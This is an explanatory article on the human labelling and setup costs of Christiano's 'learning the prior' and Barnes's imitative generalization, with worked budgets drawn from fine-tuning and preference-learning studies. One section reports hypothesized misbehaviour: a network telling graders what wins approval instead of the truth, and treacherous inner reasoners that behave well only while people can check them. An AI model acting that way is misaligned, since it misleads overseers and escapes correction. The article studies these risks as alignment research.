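# The cost of labelling test inputs in learning the prior and imitative generalization

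## Training data, deployment inputs and what a label costs

Learning the prior and imitative generalization are two versions of one AI safety proposal for using a machine learning model on inputs that differ from its training data. Paul Christiano proposed learning the prior in 2020, when he was a researcher at OpenAI. Beth Barnes described a simplified version, which grew out of her work with him there, in *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)* (2021). In both versions, people judge the new inputs with the help of a background text learned from the old data, and a neural network learns to imitate their judgements.

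People's time costs money, and a scheme that needs too much of it will lose out to the ordinary practice of training a network on the old data and hoping that it generalizes to the new. Nobody appears to have published a full-scale trial, and Barnes herself called the idea "more of a research proposal than an algorithm". Estimates of its cost therefore have to rest on arithmetic and measurements of similar work.

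### Two rules that fit the same photographs

The labelled training data, D, is a large set of pairs (x, y), where x is an input, such as a photograph, and y is the correct label, such as the breed of the dog in it. A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, and training adjusts them until the network's outputs match the labels in D. D* is the set of inputs the network receives in deployment, or actual use (Barnes writes D′). These inputs have no labels and may look unlike anything in D.

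In Barnes's example, every husky in D stands on snow, while some of the huskies in D* stand on grass. One rule that fits D is that a husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf. Another is that a photograph shows a husky if it has many white pixels in its bottom half. Both rules do equally well on D, so a network could follow the second, score perfectly in training, and then fail on the huskies on grass in D*.

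Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising beliefs in the light of evidence, makes the point exact. Let h₁ be the wolf rule and h₂ the snow rule. Then

P(h₁ | D) / P(h₂ | D) = [P(h₁) / P(h₂)] × [P(D | h₁) / P(D | h₂)].

Both rules predict the labels in D equally well, so the last fraction equals 1 and drops out. That leaves the ratio of the priors, which compares how plausible the rules were before anyone looked at the data. Most people would give the wolf rule a much higher prior, because they take breed names to refer to dogs rather than the ground under them.

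A network's prior amounts to what *Notes on Learning the Prior*, a 2022 explainer, calls inductive bias: the features of its architecture and training process that make it more likely to fit some functions than others. It includes no such opinion about dogs. Depending on the details, training may settle on the function with the smallest weights or the one that step-by-step adjustment reaches most easily. In either case, that function could well be one that counts white pixels.

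Out-of-distribution generalization is what a model does on inputs unlike those it trained on. In the contrasting case, called IID (independent and identically distributed), the inputs in training and in use are random draws from the same pool. If the labelled photographs had been a random sample of D*, some of the huskies in them would have stood on grass. The snow rule would have misclassified those huskies, and training would have pushed the network away from the rule.

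### Why Christiano calls this a safety problem

Misnamed dogs are an accuracy problem, which a more varied set of photographs would fix. A universal prior gives some weight to every computable way of making predictions, and a theorem suggests that with enough data, choosing such a prior over a rival hardly matters. If P is a universal prior and Q is any computable rival, there is a constant c > 0 such that P(x) > c·Q(x) for every possible sequence of data x. In logarithms, P's total shortfall against Q stays below log(1/c) however long the sequence runs. Christiano accepts the theorem but points out that real data sets are finite. A bounded shortfall can still be large, and it can fall on the few predictions that matter most.

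Christiano's first worry concerns questions whose answers people cannot check. A network might answer them accurately, or it might give whatever answer will look best to its graders. The two policies produce the same answers wherever graders can reliably tell right from wrong, so D cannot separate them, just as it cannot separate the wolf from the snow. *Notes on Learning the Prior* gives Christiano's reason for expecting the second policy: it involves only things that people can verify, so it may be much simpler, and networks tend to learn simple fits. People would then base serious decisions on predictions chosen to win their approval. Christiano also worries that AI systems seeking influence for their own ends could exploit knowledge that people cannot check, and that systems built to serve people could lose to them.

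The second worry is treachery. A program that pursues its own goal has a reason to predict well only while people can check its predictions and correct it. Christiano's account of how training might produce such a program depends on the prior being poor. In a programming language where every character had to be written ten times, the shortest way to write something complicated would be to write a small interpreter for a better language and use that language for the rest. Similarly, if a network has a poor prior, its easiest good fit to the data may be an inner reasoner that has worked out a better prior for itself. The network's behaviour on D* then depends on that reasoner's aims, which nobody chose. Christiano therefore calls the prior "wrong", and his remedy is to give the outer system a prior good enough that no inner reasoner can beat it.

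These concerns rest on argument rather than observation. Christiano thought both problems were huge obstacles in theory, but was unsure how serious either would be in practice. The husky case doesn't depend on such speculation, and it is reason enough to want some control over how a model generalizes.

### People carry the lesson, networks imitate

People handle the step from D to D*, and networks are used only on inputs from the same pool as their training inputs. D is too large for a person to read, so a search is used to find a text z that states what there is to learn from it. The search selects z*, the candidate that best combines plausibility to people with a good fit to D. A person then takes z* as true and judges the right answer for a single input from D*, which produces a test label. The organisers buy test labels for a random sample of D*, train a network to reproduce them, and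 run the network on the rest. Training a fast model to imitate a slow source of judgements is called distillation. Here the network only has to fill in between human judgements on inputs of the kind it trained on, while a person using z* makes the leap from snow to grass.

One could object that the imitating network also has a strange prior, so the same problem returns. Christiano answers that a strange prior does harm when deployment inputs differ from training inputs, and that random sampling from D* removes this difference. But random sampling only makes answers good on average. A model that fails disastrously on one input in ten million would almost certainly show no failures in a sample of a few thousand. Christiano conceded this and left such rare failures to other methods. He claimed that without trustworthy labels on D*, nobody could even tell a good answer from a bad one there.

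A short z* also limits the quality of the result, because the network can learn no more than a person with a few pages of notes can judge. Christiano wanted to allow a z the size of a library, which no labeller could read, so he turned to two older proposals for using AI to help people. In amplification, a person answers a hard question by handing parts of it to AI assistants. New assistants then train on the results, and the process repeats with these better assistants. In debate, two AI systems argue for different answers to a question, quoting whatever parts of z help their case, and a person judges which answer has the better support.

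### A formula and one set of figures

The spending falls into a part that happens once and parts that do not. The setup cost is whatever it takes to find z*. The recurring cost is the price of test labels, which the organisers must pay again whenever they need new ones. Let n be the number of test labels they buy and N the number of deployment inputs that those labels serve. Then

cost per deployment input = (setup cost + n × minutes per label × wage per minute) / N + computation for one answer.

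This worked example uses invented round numbers: N is 1 million inputs, a label takes 10 minutes, and a labeller earns 50 dollars an hour. One label then costs 8.33 dollars. The organisers could label all of D* by hand and do without a network, or buy n = 5,000 labels and distil.

| | Label all 1,000,000 inputs | Label 5,000 inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Hours of work | 166,667 | 833 |
| Wages | $8.33 million | $41,667 |
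| Wages per deployment input | $8.33 | 4.2 cents |

At 2,000 working hours a year, the work in the left-hand column would take about 83 people one year, and the work in the right-hand column would take one person five months.

The saving comes entirely from the ratio n/N, which here is 1 to 200. The number of labels the network needs depends on how hard the judgements are to imitate and how much error the users will tolerate, but not on the number of inputs, provided they all come from the same pool. The same 5,000 labels would cost 4.17 dollars per input if they served only 10,000 inputs, and a twentieth of a cent or less if they served 100 million. The setup cost is also spread across the inputs, so at N = 1 million, every 10,000 dollars spent on finding z* adds one cent per input. Setting n to zero would remove the wages, but it would mean trusting a network to extrapolate after all.

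### What expert labellers earn and how long they take

The assumed wage of 50 dollars an hour is on the low side for expert work. Mercor, a San Francisco firm that hires professionals to assess AI systems' work, claims on its website to pay an average of 86 dollars an hour, according to Angelo (2026), in *Chief people officers—and Jamie Dimon—say AI can’t learn ‘human skills.’*, a report for Fortune. At that wage, a ten-minute label costs 14.33 dollars, and 5,000 labels cost 7.2 cents per deployment input. One Mercor advertisement for domain experts, *Expert Model Trainer*, offers from 50 dollars, the assumed wage, to 140 dollars an hour.

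Across the whole market, 50 dollars looks more typical. AITraining.jobs' *AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs* (2026) gives that as the median of 3,262 advertised rates on 49 platforms, counted on 5 December 2026, though the count mixes specialists with transcribers and general annotators. For mathematics and science roles open to US residents, AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* puts the median at 90 dollars. In law, medicine and finance, the medians of single platforms run from 24 to 300 dollars. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reported that recruiters have offered civil rights attorneys as much as 400 dollars an hour. At that rate, the 5,000 labels would cost 33 cents per input. These are advertised rates, and actual pay may differ.

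The buyer also pays more than the wage. Sacra, an investment research firm, estimates that contractors receive 60 to 70 percent of Mercor's gross revenue. If that holds for a typical job, an expert paid 86 dollars an hour costs the client 123 to 143 dollars an hour, and the cost of the labels in the example rises to between 10 and 12 cents per input.

Labelling can cost far less in university research. *MRMR* (2025), a test of how well AI systems retrieve expert material that combines text and images, paid annotators a base rate of 7 dollars an hour, in line with teaching assistants' pay at their universities. *ORCA* (2026), a test of translating data-science code, paid 24 dollars to people with five to ten years of professional experience.

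Those two projects also recorded how long the work took, which matters as much as the wage because the formula multiplies the two. Annotating one *MRMR* question took 10 minutes on average, and a second person needed another 4 to validate it. In *ORCA*, a small translation took about 20 minutes plus 15 for verification, and a whole project took an hour and a half plus an hour for verification. At 50 dollars an hour, 14 minutes per label comes to 5.8 cents per deployment input, 35 minutes to 14.6 cents, and two and a half hours to 62.5 cents. The assumed 10 minutes therefore suits fairly quick expert judgements that nobody checks.

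Neither project asked anyone to reason from a background text such as z*, so labelling with z* could take longer. A short z* adds little time, since a worker who studies it for an hour and then supplies fifty labels spends an extra 1.2 minutes on each. A long z* that workers must consult for every input would add much more. *Notes on Learning the Prior* describes a hypothetical person who may spend a few hours with Wikipedia before each answer. At 50 dollars an hour, three hours of work makes a label cost 150 dollars. 5,000 such labels cost 750,000 dollars, or 75 cents per input across a million inputs.

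The last term in the formula, the computation for one answer, has changed the most. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, a summary of research at the institute Epoch AI, estimate that in January 2025 it cost about 30 cents per question for OpenAI's o3 model to score 75 percent on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents per question, according to the same research as quoted by Tabarrok (2026) in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*. Exam questions are only a stand-in for whatever a distilled network would have to answer, but at these rates the computation for a million answers would have cost 300,000 dollars in early 2025 and 400 dollars by mid-2026, compared with 41,667 dollars in wages for the 5,000 test labels.

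## Human forecasts on a random sample of future questions

The worked example assumed 5,000 test labels. *Learning the prior* (Christiano, 2020) builds up the scheme from a case that needs no machine learning, and those steps show what the real number depends on.

His example is forecasting. D holds questions from the last few years with their outcomes, and D* holds questions about the coming years that matter for somebody's plans. Nobody can look up the answers to the questions in D* yet, so a careful person's forecast is the best label available at any price.

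### From every question to a sample

If both sets are small, an organisation can hire someone to study all of D and then forecast every question in D*. That takes N forecasts plus the reading time.

Suppose D* is too large for people to forecast in full, but D is still small enough to read. People forecast only a random sample of D* and a network f imitates them on the rest, so the number of human forecasts falls from N to n. The amount of reading does not fall with it, because every forecaster has to know D, or at least the parts relevant to the question. If D takes 100 hours to read and five people share the forecasting, they spend a total of 500 hours reading before they produce any labels. At 50 dollars an hour, that costs 25,000 dollars, more than half of what the 5,000 labels cost.

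The number n does not depend on N for the same reason that a poll of 1,000 random voters is about as accurate for a large country as for a city. Sampling error depends on how many people the pollster asks, and hardly at all on how many there are. Something similar holds for training. Suppose training picks f from a set H of possible functions. Let ε be the largest acceptable gap between how often f disagrees with the forecasters on the labelled sample and how often it would disagree with them across all of D*. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about random samples, keeps the gap within ε for every function in H at once, with probability at least 1 − δ, if

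n ≥ [ln |H| + ln(2/δ)] / (2ε²).

The formula for n does not include N, so a pool of 100 million questions needs no larger a sample than a pool of 10,000. The sample does need to be larger when there are more functions to choose from or when more accuracy is required. It must also be drawn at random from the whole pool, and it cannot include questions that nobody has written yet.

For a real network, the formula is far too cautious to guide spending, so the number of labels needed has to be measured. A network with 8 billion adjustable numbers of 16 bits each can take 2 to the power of 128 billion forms. With ε at five percentage points, the formula gives about 18 trillion labels. Networks need vastly fewer in practice, largely because they have already learned a great deal from text before they are trained on any labels.

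### How many labels imitation has taken

Nobody appears to have measured n for forecasts that people make with a background text. The nearest evidence comes from fine-tuning, which is further training of a network already trained on large amounts of text. Je and Raffel (2025), in *Efficiently Estimating Data Efficiency for Language Model Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, on 30 tasks from medicine, law, finance and other fields. They used between 50 and 5,000 randomly chosen examples per task. The number of examples needed to reach human-level accuracy ranged from a few dozen to thousands, but performance usually levelled off before 2,500 to 5,000. The assumed 5,000 labels would therefore have been enough for most of these tasks.

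Accuracy can level off before it reaches human level. It rose from 48 percent to 99 percent on telling valid arguments from invalid ones, but only from 39 percent to 74 percent on ANLI, where people score 92 percent. ANLI tests whether one statement follows from another, with items designed to trip up language models. Performance on two broad exams, MMLU and the medical test MedMCQA, stayed below about three quarters of human level even after 10,000 examples. Both exams demand a lot of factual knowledge, which a few thousand examples may not supply. Forecasts about the coming years probably resemble these exams more than the easier tasks, although a larger model would start with more of the knowledge.

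An organisation cannot know in advance which kind of task it has, so Je and Raffel devised a way to predict from 32 labelled examples how many labels a task will need. For a target of 90 percent of human-level performance, buying 5,000 labels at once wasted an average of 2,602, worth about $21,700 at $8.33 each. Their prediction method wasted 701 labels and needed one extra training run. Buying labels in steps and retraining after each step wasted none but took five extra runs. On these figures, buying in steps is cheaper than predicting if a training run costs less than about $1,460, which is usually true for a model of this size.

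Most of those tasks have an answer key, whereas a test label records a person's judgement. Krause and Chang (2025), in *Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels*, came closer to the scheme by training Google models to judge advertisements as the company's policy experts would. A model with 3.25 billion parameters agreed with the experts better after training on 250 to 450 expert labels than after training on about 100,000 labels from crowdworkers. Its score on Cohen's kappa, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement, rose from 0.36 to 0.56 on an easier task and from 0.23 to 0.38 on a harder one. The experts agreed with one another at 0.81 and 0.78, so the model was still not a substitute for them, and further rounds of labelling had stopped helping.

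Krause and Chang also chose which advertisements to label rather than drawing them at random. They sent the experts pairs of similar advertisements that the model had classified differently. This was sensible for their purpose because fewer than 1 percent of the advertisements in actual use are clickbait, so a random sample of 450 would contain about four examples at most. About 40 percent of the examples in their final sets were positive.

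Such a selection is risky for Christiano's scheme because the sampling argument no longer applies. *Can Programs Replace LLM Judges?* (2026) reports what can go wrong when judging whether documents are relevant to a search topic. More than half of the labelled documents for a topic were relevant, and methods fitted to those labels then called too many other documents relevant. The error did most damage on topics where relevant documents were rare. The paper's own method used 16 labels per topic, while older classifiers used 64 to 256 and agreed better with the human assessors. If a pool of questions covered 50 topics that had to be learned separately, 64 to 256 labels per topic would total 3,200 to 12,800.

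The smallest label counts come from methods that adjust or combine a language model's ratings without retraining the model, partly because fine-tuning is difficult when labels are scarce, as *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (2025) notes. *AutoMetrics* (Ryan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that its method stopped improving after about 80 human ratings. But the method's rankings matched people's only moderately, with correlations between 0.15 and 0.38 on five tasks using the stronger model. In *LLM-Rubric* (2025), a model that predicted the scores of individual human judges had almost stopped improving by 590 to 741 rated dialogues, roughly 30 per judge at the top of that range. In *Can Finetuing LLMs on Small Human Samples Increase Heterogeneity* (2025), fine-tuning on as few as 30 human observations made the spread of a model's survey answers much more like the human spread, but none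 of the models reliably reproduced the relationships between variables in the human data. A realistic spread would not be enough for a forecasting network, which has to get the individual answers right.

A low label count can also leave out a lot of other work. Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, built automated judges of AI news reporting, using about 230 expert-labelled items for judging sources and 100 for neutrality. On new items, the judges scored 0.81 to 0.97 against the experts' consensus, where 1 is perfect. But the team also spent several hundred hours interviewing experts in various fields to develop the method. At 50 dollars an hour, 300 hours would cost 15,000 dollars, the same as 1,800 ten-minute labels.

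Larger data sets can improve imitation. In *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of LLM Judges to Human Annotation Policy*, Janusko, Kleinkop and colleagues (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter model on 9,615 chatbot replies that three people had each rated for bias, toxicity and personalization. It agreed with the human ratings better than two OpenAI models that had only written instructions. Training a model to write replies that people prefer takes even more data. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) needed just under 20,000 choices between replies to match a standard method that used 200,000. They extrapolate that a million labels could be as effective as a billion.

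A first budget of a few hundred to 5,000 labels therefore looks reasonable for a judgement with a short answer. At $8.33 each, 250 labels cost $2,083. If N is 1 million, that is 0.2 cents per question, compared with 4.2 cents for 5,000 labels. Requiring f to match expert forecasters closely could cost more, and in some of these studies extra labels stopped helping well before the match was that close.

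### The network still has a bias of its own

ESRogs, a reader of Christiano's post, objected that the imitating network has a strange prior of its own. Another reader, wangscarpet, illustrated the point with two networks that have different architectures but are trained on the same human forecasts. They will almost certainly give different answers to some new questions. The forecasters' beliefs cannot explain the difference, because both networks learned from the same labels.

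Christiano wrote that the generalization now came "entirely from human beliefs". He later explained that he meant generalization from one pool of inputs to another.

A calculation supports his reply that a network's bias does little harm within a single pool. If a rival rule disagrees with the forecasters on a share p of D*, the chance that n random labels include none of those disagreements is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is about 5 percent for n = 5,000 and p = 0.06 percent. A rival rule that fits all 5,000 labels is therefore unlikely to disagree with the forecasters on more than about 600 questions in a million. No such limit applied to the snow rule for huskies, because the labels in D were not a random sample of D*. The figure of 600 applies to a single rule fixed in advance. Training selects from a huge number of rules, so the true figure could be higher, but more labels still reduce it.

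In the experiment by Janusko and colleagues, a trained version of Llama 3.1 8B agreed with human toxicity ratings at about 0.75 on new replies from the the collection used for training, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. On ToxiGen, a collection of isolated statements unrelated to shopping chatbots, the same model's agreement was at best 0.41. Some of the drop may come from differences in how the two projects collected their ratings. Training also helped on ToxiGen, but much less reliably than on inputs like those in the training set.

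Random sampling leaves another gap besides rare failures. Christiano agreed with a reader that f would remain vulnerable to adversarial examples, which are inputs deliberately altered to fool a network. The sampling argument does not cover these inputs because an attacker does not draw them at random from D*.

### A text that replaces the data

In the last stage of the post, D contains perhaps billions of examples, and forecasters read a few pages of z instead. The pages might set out some explicit forecasting models, ways to extend trends, important background assumptions and estimates of many quantities. The chosen text, z*, is the one that maximizes

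log Prior(z) + Σ log f(y | x, z), with the sum running over every pair (x, y) in D.

Prior(z) is the plausibility a person gives z before looking at the data. The term f(y | x, z) is the network's estimate of the probability a person who accepted z would give to answer y when forecasting question x. Since y is what happened, the sum is higher for texts that would have led people to forecast the past well.

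*Notes on Learning the Prior* explains that the formula follows from Bayes' theorem. If the outcomes are independent given z, the probability of z given D is proportional to Prior(z) times the product of the probabilities that z gives to the individual outcomes. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum and doesn't change which z is best. The network answers in place of the person because nobody could answer billions of questions again for every candidate text.

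Suppose one text about an epidemic assumes that the disease spreads fast, and another assumes that it spreads slowly. One past question is whether cases passed 10,000 by June, and they did. Someone who accepts the fast-spread text would have given that outcome a probability of 80 percent, and someone who accepts the slow-spread text 20 percent. The fast-spread text therefore gains ln(0.8/0.2), or 1.39, over the slow-spread text. If people found the slow-spread text 100 times as plausible beforehand, it starts with a lead of ln 100, or 4.6, which four such questions would overturn.

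Every term in the sum concerns a single past question, and the plausibility judgement involves no data. People therefore never have to reason about more than one data point at a time, however large D is, and a computer adds up the terms. But no person looks at the data as a whole, so if a pattern shows only across thousands of cases, the search has to find a z that includes it.

Christiano argued that f would not score better by storing what it learned from D in its many parameters and leaving z empty, because it is trained only to predict what a person would say given z. Facts about the data improve the score only if they are in z, where people can inspect them.

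Because the sum adds up f's errors across questions, f must also compare texts very accurately, or small errors will outweigh the human prior that the scheme exists to apply. Suppose D has a million questions and f wrongly scores one text 0.0001 higher than another on each. The errors add up to 100, while a text that people find a million times as plausible as another gets a lead of only 13.8 from the prior.

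In the simple formula, z is one definite hypothesis, but Christiano wanted z to express uncertainty too, such as a range for how many people each patient infects. The prior term then becomes a penalty for how far z departs from what people believed beforehand.

This last stage needs three kinds of human judgement: forecasts for various candidate texts, to train f during the search; judgements of plausibility; and the n forecasts on D* that people make with z*. In reply to a reader, Christiano ruled out replacing the human forecasts on D* with those of an f trained only on questions from D, because f would again have to extrapolate. He called for separate models for D and D*, or one model trained on questions from both.

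### Savings in the search, and two doubts

The post suggests saving effort in the search by training the network to predict people's forecasts only for texts close to the current z. Christiano thought this might be little harder than learning to predict forecasts made without a text. It saves less when z changes a lot during the search, because old forecasts are then of little use for predicting what people would conclude from the new text, and the organisers have to collect more.

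People can also report ratios of plausibility. To decide between z and a new candidate z′, the search needs only log Prior(z′) − log Prior(z), the logarithm of such a ratio. A person can judge that z′ is three times as plausible as z without giving an absolute probability for either, which for several pages of detailed claims would be tiny and very hard to estimate. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) likewise observes that comparisons are often easier and more reliable than absolute scores when training AI systems on human preferences. But a bare choice between two texts is not enough, because a person could make the same choice whether one text seemed slightly more plausible or a thousand times as plausible, and the formula gives very different values in those two cases.

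If asking a person to judge every candidate text is too slow, a second network could learn to predict people's plausibility judgements. The search would then tend to pick texts that this network overrates, so people would still need to check the top candidates.

Christiano doubted whether this approach could compete with ordinary training. Finding z*, learning an f that takes a text into account, or doing both together might be much harder than fitting a network directly to D. To make the search easier, he suggested having people propose texts, or changes to the current one, and training a network to imitate their proposals. The search could then run over a compact internal code for such proposals instead of over raw text. He was fairly optimistic that research could solve these problems. In later comments he sounded less confident, because he had come to expect that z would have to be about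 as large as the network it competes with, which is far too long for a labeller to read.

He also doubted the quality of the forecasts. A person with a few pages of notes will not do as well as one who has practised on D for years, and a network trained directly on D may do better than either. Christiano wanted the scheme to match such a network even on inputs like those in D, where ordinary training works best. Extra test labels cannot close this gap. If the forecasters are right on 80 percent of questions and f's answers differ from theirs on 5 percent, f will be right on between 75 and 85 percent. Perfect imitation would bring it to 80 percent, and any reliable gain beyond that would require better forecasts, which could come from a better z, more time per question or help from AI.

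## Imitative generalization on dog photographs, counted label by label

Christiano's forecasting scheme needs judgements about plausibility, past questions and new questions. Barnes's example with dog photographs needs the same work, but she sets it out as a procedure, so we can count the hours. On reasonable figures, people do most of the work before anyone labels a photograph from D*.

In Barnes's example, z is an instruction book for naming breeds. The example assumes that the labellers know what dogs look like but not what a husky is, and that no published guide exists. Barnes concedes that nobody would need the scheme for dogs in practice, because an employer would give the workers a breed guide or let them study D and take notes. The scheme is for cases where the link between input and label is too complicated for people to work out from examples.

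### What people do at each step

The appendix to *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)* lists four steps. In step 1, people judge how plausible z is. They would rate a book containing the wolf rule as more plausible than one containing the snow rule. A network then learns to predict these judgements.

In step 1, labellers also make judgements about D. A labeller sees a photograph, the book and a breed, and judges how plausible that breed is if the book is right. A husky on snow scores well under both books, so these judgements can't rule out the snow rule, but they can rule out a book that describes huskies as small and short-haired. A second network learns to predict the judgements, which lets a computer score any new book on the whole of D.

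In step 2, a computer searches for z*. Step 3 runs alongside the search. As z changes, the two networks have to score books unlike those they trained on, so people judge the current books and the networks train again. Without these judgements, the search would have the same out-of-distribution problem that the scheme is meant to solve.

In step 4, people use z* to label photographs from D*. A labeller looks at a husky on grass, reads that huskies are large, fluffy and wolf-like, and judges how likely the dog is to be a husky. A third network learns to imitate these test labels.

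### An invented budget

Suppose the search takes 20 rounds. In each round, people make 200 comparisons between versions of z, at 30 minutes each, and 2,000 judgements about photographs in D, at 10 minutes each. They then supply the 5,000 test labels from the earlier example.

| Work | Judgements | Hours | Share of hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing versions of z | 4,000 | 2,000 | 21% |
| Judging answers in D | 40,000 | 6,667 | 70% |
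| Test labels on D* | 5,000 | 833 | 9% |

Setup takes 8,667 hours. At 50 dollars an hour, that costs 433,333 dollars, or 43 cents per input across a million inputs, compared with 4.2 cents for the test labels. If the organisers had to keep replacing all the test labels, the total spent on them would exceed the setup cost only with the eleventh batch of 5,000, counting the first. A very large z would make setup an even larger share of the total cost, because people would need much more than 30 minutes to compare two versions of it.

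These figures assume that people label only a sample of D*. This fits the main text of Barnes's post, where a model learns from people's labels and then labels other photographs in D*. But in step 4 of the appendix, people judge every input in D*. With a million inputs, that takes 166,667 hours instead of 833, so test labels take up 95 percent of all human time and total wages rise from $475,000 to $8.8 million. It would also leave no photographs for the third network to label, unless more arrived from the same source. The appendix makes more sense if D* there means a sample from a larger pool, which matches how Barnes introduces it, as a set of questions "drawn from" a distribution.

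Step 1 has the same ambiguity. Taken literally, it requires a judgement on every photograph in D for each z. If D held a million photographs, judging them all for one z would take 166,667 hours. Barnes writes elsewhere in the appendix that being able to sample these judgements is enough, and the budget is based on that reading.

Ten minutes is probably too long for a photograph. *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet* (Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues, 2020) came close to measuring step 4. Five of the researchers sorted 2,000 photographs into 1,000 classes, 118 of them dog breeds, using their own labelling guide and 100 example pictures per class. They took a median of 26 seconds per photograph, but a few hard ones took up to 40 minutes. The whole task took a median of 36 hours, an average of 65 seconds per photograph. At this speed, 5,000 test labels take 90 hours and cost 4,500 dollars.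 The time for judgements on D falls to 720 hours, and test labels fall to 3 percent of the total.

The guide took far more work. It described the distinguishing features of 431 classes, and the labellers trained for about two months before the test. They also consulted American Kennel Club material and a dog competition judge, which Barnes's example rules out.

The same experiment supports the main reason for paying people to label, which is that their accuracy holds up better than a network's when the photographs change. Half of the photographs came from the original ImageNet collection and half from a later attempt to reproduce it. Each person's accuracy differed by at most one percentage point between the halves, while the networks lost between 5 and 8 points on the later one. However, this shift was much milder than moving every husky from snow to grass, and the labellers were unusually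 well trained. They were also weakest on dogs, which appeared in nine of the ten photographs that all five people got wrong.

### How many rounds the search needs

Most of the budget depends on step 3, for which there is evidence from a similar procedure. Barnes cites *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019), which reports an OpenAI experiment that Christiano took part in. People chose the best of four texts written by a language model, a second network learned to predict their choices, and the researchers then trained the language model to score well with that network. In the runs where people also judged new texts as the model's writing changed, the researchers trained the predicting network once and retrained it 19 times, which matches the 20 rounds in the budget.

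Fresh judgements mattered on only some tasks. For continuing a story in a cheerful or descriptive style, 5,000 choices collected in advance worked as well as 5,000 collected during training. For summaries, with 60,000 choices, people preferred the model trained on fresh judgements about 65 percent of the time. If the search for z starts close to where it ends, step 3 may need few labels. The rounds can also differ in size. Ziegler and colleagues gathered three quarters of the later labels in the first half of training.

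Twenty rounds may also be more than necessary. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of a similar procedure, using a large model in place of the human judges. For most methods, the gains shrank after the third round. Training on the judgements from all rounds worked far better than training on only the latest ones, so old judgements are still somewhat useful when z changes. With four rounds in the invented budget, setup takes 1,733 hours, test labels take a third of the total time, and the cumulative time spent on test labels exceeds setup time with the third batch.

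Asghari and colleagues reported a tenfold saving with a method that updates its networks after every 64 choices and selects pairs of replies whose ranking is uncertain. If it worked equally well for z, setup would shrink further, to 867 hours, about the same as one batch of test labels. However, the choices in their experiment also came from a model imitating people, and both experiments improved a chatbot's replies, which are much shorter than an instruction book and easier to vary.

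The hours in the budget also leave out quality control. Ziegler and colleagues used test questions to find poor labellers and discarded their work, and they note that on a short project this can easily take more human time than the labelling. Collecting judgements while the networks were training made quality control harder, because bad labels sometimes reached the network before anyone noticed the bad labeller. They recommended collecting judgements in large batches and pausing between batches to check them.

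### Comparisons instead of scores

Barnes would have people choose the more plausible of two books, or of two answers given one book, rather than estimate probabilities. Ziegler and colleagues had tried ratings from 1 to 10 but gave them up because good labellers used the scale differently and their scores drifted as the texts changed. Such drift would be a serious problem in step 3, where judgements from different rounds have to be consistent.

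Comparisons are also quicker when the two versions are nearly the same. If only the entry for huskies differs, the labellers can skip the rest of the book. At 5 minutes per comparison instead of 30, the 4,000 comparisons take 333 hours instead of 2,000. But repeat judgements may use up some of the time saved, because labellers often disagree. In the OpenAI experiment, two labellers picked the same text out of four only 38 to 46 percent of the time, against 25 percent by chance. If three people have to judge each pair, the labelling hours triple.

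A network turns comparisons into scores by fitting a formula such as

P(people choose A over B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)),

where r is the score. If people choose A three times out of four, A's score is ln 3, or 1.1, higher than B's. Many choices together therefore give some of the information about strength that a single choice lacks. But the formula measures how reliably people choose A, which is different from how much more probable they think it is, and unanimous choices don't show the size of the lead.

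The size of the difference in plausibility between two books matters when an implausible book fits D slightly better than a plausible one. Ziegler and colleagues rescaled their scores to a standard range, which did no harm in their experiment but would lose that information here. People would still have to estimate some of these differences directly, which takes longer than choosing the more plausible book.

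### Sharing weights among the three networks

Barnes proposes that the three networks share weights, the numbers adjusted during training. The networks for D and D* have almost the same job, which is to predict how a person will apply a book to a photograph. By step 4, the shared part has already learned from 40,000 judgements on D, so fewer than 5,000 test labels might be enough. If half were enough, the organisers would save 417 hours, or 4 percent of the budget. Sharing also saves computation, but computation already costs little compared with wages.

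Ziegler and colleagues tried several times to share weights between the network that predicted people's choices and the one that wrote the texts, but failed. They had at most 60,000 human choices but 2 million practice texts, and the combined network could not do both tasks well without overfitting the choices. Sharing may work better for Barnes's three networks, because they all imitate human judgements and the largest label set in the budget is only ten times the smallest. But whatever the shared weights learn about snow from D carries over to D*, and a smaller set of test labels has to correct it.

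### An annotated network in place of a book

Changing what z is could save the most labelling work. Barnes suggests making it a neural network with notes on what its parts detect, such as "Neuron 327 indicates the presence of dog ears". To label a photograph, a person runs the network and combines the features it detects, such as a fluffy coat, pointed ears and a tail, into a judgement. Barnes compares this with a blind person labelling photographs, who would have to work through each picture pixel by pixel from text alone but could manage the task with a list of detected features.

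If this cut each judgement from 10 minutes to 2, the test labels would take 167 hours instead of 833. People use the same z in steps 1 and 3, so the time spent on judgements on D would also fall, from 6,667 hours to 1,333. The total saving would be 6,000 hours, or 300,000 dollars, with only a ninth of it coming from the test labels.

No experiment appears to have measured that saving in time, but some have tested whether detected features help people classify correctly. Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, had 705 people sort emails into legitimate and fraudulent, or sparrows into two species. Some saw which of six features a network had detected, such as time pressure in an email or a striped chest on a bird. On emails, people were right 76 percent of the time without help, 81 percent when they saw only the network's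 answer, and 83 percent when they also saw the features. The difference between the last two figures was not statistically significant. The features did help on emails that the network misclassified, raising accuracy from 55 percent with the answer alone to 68 percent.

In both tasks, the benefits appeared only when people found the task difficult, could easily identify the features, and changed features to see how this affected the answer. Changing features takes time, and *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025) concludes that it may not be practical for all users. Participants made more changes when the network was inaccurate, so the extra time spent on poor annotations could offset the time saved by good ones.

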